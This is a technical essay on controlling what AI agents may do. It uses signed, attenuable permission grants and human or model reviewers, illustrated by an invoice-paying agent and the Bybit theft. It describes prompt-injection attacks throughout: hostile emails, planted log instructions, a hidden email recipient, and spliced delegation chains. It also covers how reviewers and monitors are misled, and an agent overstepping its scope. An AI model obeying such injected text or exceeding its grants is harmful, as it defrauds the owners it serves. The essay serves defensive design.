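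Enrolment also has two versions. The device can send its public key to the service over a channel that the agent cannot forge, or the service can send the device a secret key, which the device uses to vouch for its public key. The invoice company already meets the condition between device and service if the owner installed the pinned key before the agent had access to the client. A bank that enrols customers remotely can use an attestation instead.

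| Device | Human and device | Device and service | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by email or text message | fails | fails | no |
| Security key without a screen | fails | holds | no |
| Bank card reader with a keypad | holds | holds if the human is honest | only with an honest human |
| Ledger hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | holds | holds | yes |
| Countersign app on an Android phone | holds | holds | yes |

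The security key fails because a touch shows only that the human agrees, and the human relies on the agent's computer to describe the request. The same is true of a YubiKey, even one that signs individual actions. A company that uses YubiKeys should therefore show the request on a separate device that the agent cannot control, and make sure the signature covers the details shown there. The company then has to trust that device too.

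The card reader cannot stop a human who wants the agent to approve payments without them, because they could leave their card in a reader connected to the computer and tell the agent the PIN. Breckenridge and colleagues call a protocol strong if it prevents even this. An owner who runs their own agent may not need a strong protocol, but a company whose staff are supposed to review large payments probably does.

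Countersign is the researchers' prototype of a strong protocol. Android gives the service evidence that the app is genuine and that the phone's operating system is intact, but on an iPhone the service has to assume the operating system is intact. The app offers no way to recover a lost key, because an owner who could export a backup could also give the key to an agent.

The proof assumes that signatures are unforgeable, that the service is honest and that the agent cannot physically press buttons. It doesn't cover whether the human reads the request. The service also has to support the protocol, so an owner who wants to protect files on their own computer needs a separate program there, out of the agent's reach, to act as the service.

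### Should the model be able to ask?

A request adds nothing to the set of allowed actions, so the client's guarantee holds whether or not the model can ask for more. The disagreement is about how requests affect the person who signs.

The case for letting an agent request more permissions is that it often detects that its grant is too narrow before the owner does. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents in companies, separates an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to approve it. If nobody answers a request in time, it ends or stays on hold and is never treated as approved.

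Kodathala and colleagues built a system of this kind, called Agent Step-Up, which handles the 620-euro payment as follows:

1. The model proposes the payment, with an explanation if it wants to give one.
2. A gateway on another machine stores the exact payment and applies the owner's policy, which requires approval.
3. The gateway gives the agent a reference number and nothing else.
4. The owner opens a page on their phone that shows the stored payment. The model's explanation appears separately, marked as untrusted.
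5. The owner's passkey signs a challenge that contains the payment's hash, the reference number and a one-time value.
6. When the agent returns with the reference number, the gateway carries out the payment it stored in step 2.

If the agent returns with a different amount, the gateway rejects the request. Kodathala and colleagues used an automated prover to show that the agent cannot obtain an approval without the human's agreement. The proof assumes that only the owner can enrol the first passkey, that the page is honest, and that the human decides from the stored details rather than the explanation. When the researchers removed any of these assumptions, the prover found an attack.

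The owner can also tick a box to allow similar payments in future. The gateway, not the model, then writes the wider grant. It always fixes the payee and every other detail of the approved payment, except the amount, which it caps, and any free text, whose length it limits. Even so, one careless tick can approve several later payments.

The opposing position is that only the owner should be able to bring up additional permissions. A model that writes requests chooses their wording and timing. It might write that the supplier will stop deliveries tomorrow, which puts pressure on the owner even when it is true. A stranger's email could lead the model to write the same sentence when it is false. The model can also keep asking. Agent Step-Up merges identical requests, allows three pending requests per user and locks out a requester after three refusals. In the researchers' simulations, repeated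 requests always succeeded without these limits and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them. The approver was a program with assumed error rates, so these figures don't predict how often a person would give in, but they suggest that limiting the number of requests is not enough.

Some OpenClaw features fit the owner-only position. OpenClaw can run an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and its *Elevated mode* explains how a user can let the agent out. An administrator must first enable the feature in the settings and list who may use it. One of those people then sends "/elevated on" in a chat. Settings for an individual agent can restrict this further but cannot extend it. Sending "/elevated full" also skips approval prompts, but OpenClaw now allows this only if two separate policies already permit commands without approval.

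The model can influence how individual commands are approved, but mostly by adding caution. When it calls the tool that runs commands, it can set "ask" to "off", "on-miss" (ask only about commands that are not on the approved list) or "always". If the owner's setting is "on-miss", the model can change it to "always" for one command but not to "off". If the owner has turned prompts off, OpenClaw ignores the model's "ask" value for commands that come from a chat. In normal tool calls, OpenClaw also ignores the model's value for a second setting, "security". A model under a stranger's control could therefore use these settings to annoy the owner with extra prompts, but it could not remove any.

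OpenClaw identifies the person behind an elevated-mode command by their chat account rather than by a signature. Its list of permitted senders can even use display names, which other people may be able to copy. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from another study in which a stranger changed their Discord name to the owner's, and the agent gave them administrative access. An account number is harder to imitate than a name, and a signed grant would remove the dependence on the chat service.

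Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also leaves permission changes to the user, who makes them through a command or a settings file. Anthropic explains that the program enforces the permission rules and that instructions in a prompt do not change what it allows.

A model can still ask for more permissions in ordinary conversation. OpenClaw's model cannot type "/elevated on" with the owner's authority, but it can write a message suggesting that the owner do so. A strict owner-only rule would have to stop the model from discussing its permissions with the owner, which would be hard to enforce and sometimes harmful. For example, the owner needs to know that the 620-euro invoice is unpaid before the supplier stops deliveries.

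The client can notify the owner without using the model's words. It already has the payee, the amount and the limit that the payment broke, so ordinary code can write the notice. In the simulations, an approver who believed any explanation on the page let 54% of attacks with false explanations succeed. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. The model would still influence which notices appear, because it chooses which payments to propose, but it could no longer add its own explanation to the notices.

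The best compromise is probably for the owner to decide in advance which requests may reach them. Ganesan's list of actions that need approval works this way. The invoice company could accept immediate requests for payments of 500 to 1,000 euros to the three known suppliers. The client would refuse anything else, such as a new payee or a higher limit for all invoices, and add the attempt to a list that the owner reads once a day. A supplier with an unusual invoice might have to wait until the next day, but the agent could not press the owner for a permanent increase.

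### When a second model does the approving

Some programs send requests to another model instead of a person. In its "auto" mode, OpenClaw runs commands on an approved list immediately and gives most others to a reviewer model, which can allow the command once, refuse it or ask a human. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* says that the reviewer asks a human only when it cannot safely approve a command itself. OpenClaw's *Safer than YOLO* presents the mode as a compromise between asking a person about every unlisted command, which it calls noisy for busy agents, and running everything without prompts.

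Whether such a reviewer grants permission depends on where its answer enters the decision. Let Accepted be the actions that the reviewer accepts. The client could combine this set with Allowed(G, R), the actions that the owner's grants cover, in two ways:

- Reviewer as a filter: actions in both Allowed(G, R) and Accepted
- Reviewer as a source of permission: actions in either Allowed(G, R) or Accepted

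A reviewer that can only remove actions cannot widen what the agent may do, even if it makes a mistake or follows a stranger's instructions. It might still help the invoice company by noticing that a supplier has sent the same bill twice. But if the client accepts any action that either a grant or the reviewer allows, the reviewer can approve payment of an invoice that no grant covers, which means a model is granting permission.

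OpenClaw's auto mode is of the second kind, with the approved list in place of signed grants. The owner approved whatever the reviewer accepts by choosing this mode, but that makes the reviewer's judgement the only limit on a large part of what the agent may do. The owner has in effect signed a grant for "reasonable commands", and a model decides what is reasonable. Nelson's draft bans natural language from the scope of a grant for the same reason.

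OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a reviewer model that can deny actions. According to OpenAI, a user can approve one denied action for a single retry. Codex adds a note of this approval to what the reviewer reads, but the reviewer can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Such a refusal is safe in the sense that it never widens permission. But the user's approval only influences a model's decision, so it doesn't have the fixed effect of a signed grant.

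Reviewers can be good at spotting attacks when they have accurate information. Kodathala and colleagues showed 15 language models 23 harmful actions and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the harmful actions when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw the details of the action, written by ordinary code. In one case, an agent described an email to the user's boss but left out a hidden second recipient. All 15 models approved the email based on this description, but refused it when they saw the full list of recipients.

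With the full details, the models also refused 16% of the harmless actions. Most of these refusals came from placeholder text in the test, such as "<report placeholder>" in place of a real report. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. But the attacks were a small fixed set, and a fraudster who adapts might succeed more often. The model and the reviewer may also make the same mistake if both read the same misleading text, such as the unverified notes that swayed several of Hu's safety monitors.

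A company can use a reviewer without relying on it for permission. Microsoft's open-source toolkit for controlling agents lets a model advise on a request, but Kodathala and colleagues found that this advice cannot replace human approval where the policy requires it. If the invoice company wants the reviewer to approve some payments without a person, the owner can sign a grant that sets a firm limit, such as payments of up to 700 euros to the three suppliers and 2,500 euros in total. The reviewer then decides which payments above 500 euros go ahead, and the client refuses anything beyond the signed limit even if the reviewer approves it.

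## What a valid signature leaves unproved

When the signature on the invoice grant passes the client's check, the client knows that the company's private key signed exactly those bytes. People easily read more into a signature than that. They might believe any of these claims:

- The company's key signed these terms.
- The owner understood the terms when signing them.
- The owner wants the agent to make this particular payment now.

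The signature proves only that the key signed the terms. The client would still pay if the owner's screen had shown different terms, or if the owner had understood the terms on Monday but no longer wanted to pay on Wednesday because the supplier's goods had arrived broken.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole cryptocurrency worth about 1.5 billion dollars from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The stolen funds included 401,347 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The FBI attributes the theft to North Korea (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded.

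A program on the Ethereum network controlled the wallet that held the ether, and it acted only on signatures from at least three people. Bybit's executives prepared and reviewed transfers on a website run by another company, Safe. According to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer, chief executive Ben Zhou and two other executives approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of Bybit's accounts. Thirty minutes later, the chief financial officer called Zhou to say that the ether was gone.

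The thieves had broken into the computer of a Safe developer and used it to alter the code of Safe's website. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that they first tricked the developer, then stole temporary credentials for Safe's cloud account. The altered website worked normally for Safe's other customers. When one of Bybit's signers approved a transfer, the website sent a different transaction to the signer's wallet and then restored the original details. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers probably saw the intended transfer on the web page throughout.

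The transaction they actually signed replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one the thieves controlled. It moved no money itself, but it let the thieves empty the wallet afterwards.

Nobody had stolen or forged a key. All three signatures matched the altered transaction, so the wallet's program correctly accepted them under its rules. Requiring three signers protects a company against one careless or dishonest person, but these three relied on the same website, so a fourth signer would probably have made the same mistake.

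Zhou kept his key on a hardware wallet, a small device with its own screen. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that he said he did not check the transaction on that screen before signing. Checking might not have helped, because when Rivas and colleagues compared how wallets display the intended and altered transactions, they found that both appear as similar-looking blocks of data that a person cannot read. The most important difference was a field that had changed from 0 to 1. Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction with a 1 in that field a month earlier, so even a signer who spotted the change could have thought it was normal.

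Sygnia, the security company that investigated for Bybit, traced the attack to malicious code from Safe's systems and found no sign of a break-in at Bybit, according to its report, quoted in DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Bybit also had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point explains in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that such systems look for unusual patterns, and that a transaction obtained by deceiving the signers can look normal.

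### Showing the owner what the key will sign

One remedy is to show the transaction on a second device that the attacker does not control. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends calculating the transaction's hash on a separate, secure computer and comparing it byte by byte with the hash on the hardware wallet. An attacker would then have to alter both. But the hash is 64 characters long, and a signer who might compare every character before moving a billion dollars probably wouldn't do so for a 430-euro invoice.

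A trusted screen is more useful if it shows something the owner can understand. Grants make this fairly easy because they contain only a few fields with fixed meanings. The owner's signing device can read the bytes it is about to sign and turn them into a summary:

> The agent may make bank transfers in euros of up to €500 each and €2,000 in total. It may send them only to ACCT-1180, ACCT-2257 or ACCT-3094, from Monday 30 November, 08:00 UTC, until Friday 4 December, 17:00 UTC.

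The device should read the fields with the same code the verifier uses, so the owner sees the limits the client will apply. It should also refuse to sign a grant containing a field it cannot display, because that field might change the meaning of the others. Account numbers are hard to recognise, so the device could add each supplier's name. The names should come from a list the owner entered on the device, since an agent that supplied them could label any account as a trusted supplier.

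This summary should leave out the model's description of the request. In the simulations described earlier, removing the agent's explanation sharply reduced the number of harmful requests that a trusting approver accepted. Anthropic made a similar choice for the automated reviewer in Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's other text, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and tool results, the reviewer did worse on a test of overeager actions.

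Fixed fields help only if they describe what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a short setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. A bank transfer is much easier to describe because most of what matters to the owner is the payee and the amount.

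A second defence is to limit what even a valid signature can do. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit's wallet program was more powerful than the company needed, and that an internal service could have checked transactions against a fixed policy. If the wallet had allowed only transfers to Bybit's own accounts, it would have rejected the altered transaction despite the three signatures. A limit on amounts would not have been enough, because the transaction moved no money. The Wilson Center suggests delaying large withdrawals, which would give a company time to notice a theft. The delay would also have to cover changes to the wallet's program, or thieves could remove the delay before withdrawing the money.

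### How carefully people review agents' requests

A readable and accurate summary does not help an owner who does not read it. Discussions of this problem often quote two approval rates from Anthropic's data on Claude Code users. Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither figure shows that users are careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless.

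Anthropic describes a more informative experiment in the later article. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

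Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the prompts with its own reviewer, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. But these differences would have to be very large for 13.6% to be reassuring. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

People can also make an effort to check and still miss the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing programming agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. An owner's feeling that they checked a payment properly is therefore weak evidence that they did.

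In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a report on three user studies, participants missed small but important errors when the display listed every step the agent had taken. A redesigned display reduced the time they took to find errors. This supports showing a summary of six or seven fields rather than a full record of the agent's work.

The effect of refusing a request can also be unclear. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued in another way, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. With a signed grant, the client applies the same limits to whatever the agent tries next.

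### One broad grant or many approvals

The owner could approve every payment separately, or sign one grant a week and let the agent work within it. Approving each payment lets the owner consider facts they could not have anticipated when signing a grant, such as a supplier's failure to deliver the goods.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared these approaches in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent attempted 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second decided only the actions that a model referred to them. The third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information,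 choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| How permission worked | People | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

This is weaker evidence against standing permissions than it first appears, because the people in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was already at work. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group did so automatically under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules blocked 31 actions without anyone having to decide again.

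Yan's results therefore apply more to rules that postpone a decision than to firm limits. It isn't clear why people who had set rules approved more. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. They rated their control about as highly as the other groups did. Yan recruited extra people only for the third group, so the assignment was not fully random, and a day with 18 decisions is too short to show what happens after 50.

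The main argument for fewer, broader grants is that people get tired of reviewing requests, while the client, which is ordinary code, refuses the fiftieth excessive payment as reliably as the first. Constant prompts can also lead people to remove the protection entirely. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

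People may also examine larger decisions more closely. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. A weekly grant resembles a plan, so an owner might read it more carefully than the fortieth payment request. The comparison is imperfect, though, because users may reject a plan simply to get a better design.

A dishonest operator could exploit fatigue. Nelson allows an owner to approve one extra action with an additional receipt, called a micro-receipt, and warns that an operator could design a task to produce many such requests in quick succession. The draft recommends a minimum interval between requests, which slows them down but does not ensure that the owner reads them.

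The evidence on fatigue supports the arrangement suggested earlier for the invoice company, in which a weekly grant covers ordinary invoices and larger ones need separate approval. The owner would then see perhaps two requests a week instead of dozens. If requests increased, the company would do better to revise the grant than to expect the owner to keep reading carefully.

### Harm within the limits

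Suppose an email arrives on Monday with a 490-euro invoice from an approved supplier for work that nobody did. The model treats the invoice as genuine and proposes the payment. The grant covers the account, currency and amount, so the client makes the transfer. Text hidden in the email could lead the model to do the same with several invoices at once.

The grant lists account numbers, so the money goes to the real supplier. An outsider who sends a false invoice can cause trouble but gains nothing directly, and an honest supplier would probably return the money. The greater danger is a dishonest supplier, or a criminal who has taken over a supplier's account.

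The company can calculate in advance how much it could lose this way:

- worst loss = the smaller of (total limit − amount already spent) and (number of payments still allowed × limit per invoice)

The invoice grant does not limit the number of payments, so the worst loss on Monday morning is the full 2,000 euros, in four payments of 500.

Narrower limits reduce different parts of this risk. The table assumes that every payment is fraudulent and starts from Monday morning.

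| Limits | Worst loss in a week | Worst loss in a day | Worst loss to one supplier in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grant as signed | €2,000 | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| With a daily limit of €600 | €2,000 | €600 | €2,000 |
| With supplier limits of €800, €700 and €500 | €2,000 | €2,000 | €800 |
| With both additions | €2,000 | €600 | €800 |
| With the total cut to €1,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 |

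A daily limit helps if the owner reads the bank statement every evening, because they can cancel the grant after losing at most 600 euros. If nobody reads the statements, the daily limit doesn't reduce the weekly loss. A company that signed the same grant every Monday without checking could lose 104,000 euros in a year.

Cutting the total to 1,000 euros halves the worst loss but would also have stopped real payments, because the company had already paid 1,180 euros by Wednesday morning. An owner who sets the limits too low will have to keep approving exceptions, which brings back the problem of fatigue.

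The client could also check facts outside the grant. For example, ordinary code could require each invoice to match a purchase order and a record of delivery. This would catch the bill for work that nobody did, as long as the agent cannot create purchase orders or delivery records.

Systems that look for suspicious behaviour are less likely to help. The risk score in Nelson's draft rises by 25 points if the agent takes the same type of action more than ten times in a minute, and by 15 after 50 actions in a session. By default, the client asks for approval at 40 points. Four fraudulent transfers to known suppliers, spread over a day, would probably stay below that.

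Some harms have no useful numerical limit. Nelson gives the example of an agent with permission to send email that reads a document with instructions to write to an attacker's address. A list of permitted recipients would stop that message. But the agent could still send a confidential file to someone on the list who should not have it, and one such email may do all the damage.

### Scope and intent

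Nelson acknowledges that the protocol "does not eliminate the semantic gap between authorized scope and authorized intent." An owner who lets an agent write to their calendar may not intend to let it delete every event, even if the software counts deletion as a form of writing. The owner could forbid deletion separately, but only if they thought of it before signing.

A model that judges each action by what the user wants can also misjudge what the user has authorised. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone too far, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that something the user had said covered the action. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the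 code.

People's wishes also change between making a rule and applying it. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants how they would want an agent to handle some of the same actions. Among those who later approved or refused each action, the outcomes matched these earlier answers only about 75% of the time. A signed grant records what the owner was willing to allow when they signed it, though an early expiry date at least makes them reconsider.

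Nelson's draft tries to narrow the gap by deriving the scope from a trial run:

1. The agent performs the task in a sandbox. Stand-ins replace its email, calendar, payment and other tools. They record each attempted action and return made-up data, so nothing real happens.
2. Software turns the record into a draft list of permitted actions, with a summary in plain language. It flags deletions, payments, programs, messages to outsiders, and any operation the agent used more than 50 times. It also suggests prohibitions on dangerous actions that the agent did not need.
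3. The owner or the operator reviews the draft and adds or removes permissions.
4. The owner signs the result as an ordinary delegation receipt.

Owners who have to guess what an agent needs may allow too much to avoid interruptions, or allow too little and then widen the permissions in frustration each time the agent gets stuck. A trial run would show the invoice company that its agent reads email and makes transfers but never deletes a message, so the grant does not need to allow deletion.

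However, the trial records what the agent did, which may not be what it should have done. If the agent forwards every invoice to an outside accounting website during the trial, the draft will include permission to send data there. The flag helps only if the owner reads it and understands why it matters. The trial can also miss rare tasks. An agent that handles one refund a month would probably finish the trial without handling any, and would then be blocked when the first refund arrived.

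The draft list also doesn't include sensible limits on amounts. It records which operations the agent used on which resources, so a trial payment of 430 euros shows that the agent needs to make transfers, but not how large they should be. The owner has to choose the limits of 500 and 2,000 euros separately. An operator that controls the trial could also run a well-behaved version of the agent and change it later, unless the receipt also fixes the agent's model and instructions.

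The draft also has a "guided mode" for operators who trust what they observed. It runs the trial, approves the resulting scope and completes the receipt in one automatic sequence. The risk flags are still available, but nobody has to look at them first. A receipt made this way can have a valid signature even if the owner never read its terms, so an owner who wants their signature to show that they read the terms should leave guided mode off.

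## Passing part of a grant to another agent

On Monday the invoice agent finds a backlog of small invoices and hires two other agents to help pay them. Both run on a bookkeeping company's machines, each with its own model and client. Agent A will pay the supplier at ACCT-1180, and agent B will pay the other two suppliers.

The helpers need permission to make transfers. Giving them copies of the invoice agent's own credential, the easiest method, would let agent A pay all three suppliers when it only needs to pay one. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) points out that a compromised prompt can direct an agent to misuse any credential it holds, so each copy gives a fraudster another agent to target. The bank could not tell which agent had made a payment, and the company could not cancel one copy without cancelling them all. If the grant names the invoice agent's key, the helpers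 would also need that private key, and could then pose as the invoice agent everywhere.

Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, describes the problem from the service's side. A person asks an agent to arrange a rental car, and that agent delegates the booking to another company's agent. The rental service then receives a request from software the customer has never dealt with. It needs proof that the authority came from the customer and that neither agent expanded its own share. The service should be able to check both without contacting the customer or the agents.

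The invoice agent's client can provide this proof by signing a narrower grant for each helper. Until now its key could only sign requests, so the owner adds a field to the original grant that lets the agent pass part of it on. The owner's grant is the parent, and the new grants are its children, or sub-grants.

| | Owner's grant | Sub-grant for agent A | Sub-grant for agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed with | owner's key | invoice agent's key | invoice agent's key |
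| Made out to | invoice agent | agent A | agent B |
| Payees | all three | ACCT-1180 | ACCT-2257, ACCT-3094 |
| Limit per invoice | €500 | €500 | €300 |
| Total limit | €2,000 | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| Valid until (UTC) | Friday 17:00 | Wednesday 17:00 | Friday 17:00 |

### Keeping every sub-grant inside the original

The rule for sub-grants is called attenuation: a grant passed on may be narrower than its parent and never wider. For a child *c* and its parent *p*, this means:

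- actions(*c*) ⊆ actions(*p*)
- resources(*c*) ⊆ resources(*p*)
- validity period(*c*) ⊆ validity period(*p*)
- conditions(*c*) ⊇ conditions(*p*)
- required approvals(*c*) ⊇ required approvals(*p*)

The last two lines are reversed because each extra condition or required approval narrows a grant. A child grant may also replace a condition with a stricter one, such as agent B's limit of 300 euros. If the owner required a person's approval for each new supplier, both sub-grants would have to require it too.

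Leaving a condition out is as bad as loosening it. A sub-grant that omitted the limit per invoice would allow a single payment of 2,000 euros. One of Hassan's test cases contains such an omission, and the verifier must reject it.

These rules imply that no chain of sub-grants, however long, permits a request that the owner's grant does not. Let g₀ be the owner's grant, let each later grant gₖ₊₁ be a child of gₖ, and let Permits(g) be the set of requests that fall within the terms of g. If a child meets the five conditions, then Permits(child) ⊆ Permits(parent), because any request that satisfies the child's terms also satisfies the parent's. The rest follows by induction:

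- Start: Permits(g₀) ⊆ Permits(g₀).
- Step: suppose Permits(gₖ) ⊆ Permits(g₀). Since Permits(gₖ₊₁) ⊆ Permits(gₖ), it follows that Permits(gₖ₊₁) ⊆ Permits(g₀).

The proof holds only if the verifier checks every step. Suppose the original limit is 500 euros per invoice, but a stranger's email leads the invoice agent to sign a sub-grant with a limit of 5,000. Agent A then passes it on to a fourth agent with a limit of 4,000. The last step narrows the grant correctly, so a verifier that compared only the last two documents would allow a payment of 4,000 euros. Hassan therefore requires the verifier to compare every neighbouring pair and to reject the whole chain if one pair fails.

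The Delegation Receipt draft leaves this gap open. Nelson has the verifier compare a sub-receipt with its immediate parent, but forbids it to repeat the full check on earlier receipts, which it reads only to measure the chain's length. The draft says the verifier checks each receipt fully when an agent presents it for an action, but a dishonest agent would never present the middle receipt, so the verifier would never fully check it.

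The verifier must also check that the documents in a chain belong together. In *chain splicing*, an attacker inserts an unrelated grant into a chain to gain more authority than anyone passed on. For example, the attacker might attach agent A's sub-grant to a grant the company signed for paying its rent. The *Glossary* of DRS, another project for signed delegation, explains that each DRS document contains a hash of the previous one to prevent this. Each sub-grant must also be signed with the key that its parent grant names as the holder.

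Nelson's draft tells the verifier to check that signature against the public key in the parent receipt. For the first hand-off, that is the owner's key, so a genuine signature by the invoice agent would fail. The draft also requires this check only if the sub-receipt contains a signature. Read literally, it would have the verifier accept a sub-receipt that a stranger had attached to the company's grant, if the stranger left the signature out.

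### Must a child be smaller than its parent?

Nelson requires the child's permitted actions to be a strict subset of the parent's, so an agent cannot pass on everything it may do. The DRS glossary has the same rule. Hassan allows the two sets to be equal, as does Niyikiza (2026) in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*.

The stricter rule presumably exists to make each agent consider what the next one needs. But agent A has one permitted action, transfers to ACCT-1180, and the only smaller set of actions is empty. Because Nelson's rule compares only actions, agent A could never hand its job to another agent, even with a lower limit and an earlier expiry. The company could avoid this by giving the invoice agent an unneeded permission to drop when it delegates, but that would widen the original grant and defeat the purpose of the rule. Nelson's own verification steps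 check only that the parent grant covers the child, so they would accept a child grant equal to its parent.

The induction also holds when grants are equal, so the weaker rule is safe. Chains still can't grow without end, because Hassan, Nelson and Niyikiza all limit their length separately. Allowing equality seems better.

Neither rule ensures that an agent passes on only what the next agent needs. In an online discussion, the commenter Muromec objected that if a model chooses the reduced scope, every sub-grant could end up allowing everything. Niyikiza replied that a person would still have to have signed such a permission at the start. So the owner's grant is the only dependable limit, and an owner who wants helper agents to have less can write a separate, lower limit for sub-grants into the original grant.

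Muromec also asked why this needs cryptography, when a filter between the agent and the bank account could enforce the same limits. Niyikiza answered that a filter works when one agent calls one service, but that the situation becomes less clear once agents delegate work to other agents. As with a single grant, signatures become worthwhile once those other agents run outside the company's own client.

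### From certificates to warrants

OAuth already lets an agent ask the authorisation server for a narrower token to give to its helper, through a procedure called token exchange. The server decides what that token allows. Niyikiza objects that the server has to take part in every hand-off, so delegation stops when the server is unavailable. Several older techniques avoid this problem.

SPKI/SDSI, a certificate system from the 1990s, was one of the first to let a recipient pass on part of a permission. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), another proposal for AI agents, names it as the ancestor of this work. Each certificate states which key issued it, which key receives the permission, what the permission covers, how long it lasts and whether the recipient may pass it on. To check a chain, the verifier takes the intersection of the permissions and of the validity periods. If one certificate allows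 500 euros and the next claims 5,000, the chain allows 500, so the verifier doesn't need to reject the second certificate.

Anyone with the first issuer's public key and the certificates can check such a chain, but online services made little use of systems of this kind. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) attributed this to the computation required, the need for coordination between organisations, and complexity. They proposed a much simpler design based on HMAC, a common type of message authentication code (MAC).

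Suppose the bank records the owner's terms under a random identifier, id. It has a secret key K and computes a code, or tag:

- t₀ = HMAC(K, id)

The bank gives id and t₀ to the invoice agent. To limit agent A to one supplier and 300 euros per payment, the invoice agent's client adds two conditions, each time using the previous tag as the key:

- t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "payee = ACCT-1180")
- t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "amount ≤ 300")

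Agent A receives id, the two conditions and t₂, but not t₀ or t₁. When it requests a payment, the bank starts from K, recomputes all three tags, compares the last one with t₂ and checks that the payment meets both conditions. To make a valid macaroon without the second condition, agent A would need t₁, which it cannot feasibly compute from t₂. It can add a third condition by computing HMAC(t₂, condition), but adding "amount ≤ 5,000" would not let it spend more, because the bank would still enforce the limit of 300.

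A macaroon can also include a condition that requires fresh proof from another service, such as one that records the owner's approvals. The bank doesn't need any relationship with that service, and Agent A cannot remove this condition either.

As with any MAC, whoever can check a macaroon can also issue one, so the bank has to do all the checking itself. Birgisson and colleagues accepted this partly because HMACs are fast. In their measurements, computing an HMAC took about 3 microseconds, while creating a key pair for RSA, an older signature scheme, took 54,000.

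Biscuit still lets holders add restrictions but uses signatures, so any program with the issuer's public key can check a token. The issuer signs a first block of basic rights together with a new public key, and includes the matching private key with the token. To narrow the token, the holder writes a block of restrictions, adds another new public key and signs both with the private key that came with the token. Before passing the token on, the holder replaces that private key with the one that matches the newly added public key. Without the old key, the recipient cannot remove the restrictions and sign a different block in their place. A holder can also seal the token so that nobody can add more blocks.

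Biscuit uses a logic language called Datalog for its rules. Datalog is flexible, but every verifier must include a program to evaluate it. Niyikiza prefers a fixed list of constraint types that a verifier can compare directly.

UCAN (User-Controlled Authorization Networks) identifies everyone in the chain by a public key. Each grant names the next holder's key, and that holder signs a sub-grant with the matching private key, without involving a central server.

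Tenuo, Niyikiza's company, follows a similar pattern for AI agents and calls its grants warrants. *Capability-Based Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), a summary of a talk by Niyikiza, describes a demonstration with agents that investigate security incidents. A triage agent gives an investigation agent a warrant to read the logs of one service. The logs contain planted instructions to read stored passwords and send data to an outside website. The verifier refuses both of the agent's requests because the warrant covers neither.

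| System | Who can check a grant | Who can narrow it | Must the issuer be online to narrow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | services that trust the authorisation server | the authorisation server, on request | yes |
| SPKI/SDSI | anyone with the first issuer's public key | a named holder, if allowed | no |
| Macaroons | only the service that issued it | anyone with a copy | no |
| Biscuit | anyone with the issuer's public key | anyone with a copy, unless it is sealed | no |
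| UCAN | anyone with the first issuer's public key | the named holder | no |
| Tenuo warrants | anyone with the first issuer's public key | the named holder, up to a maximum depth | no |

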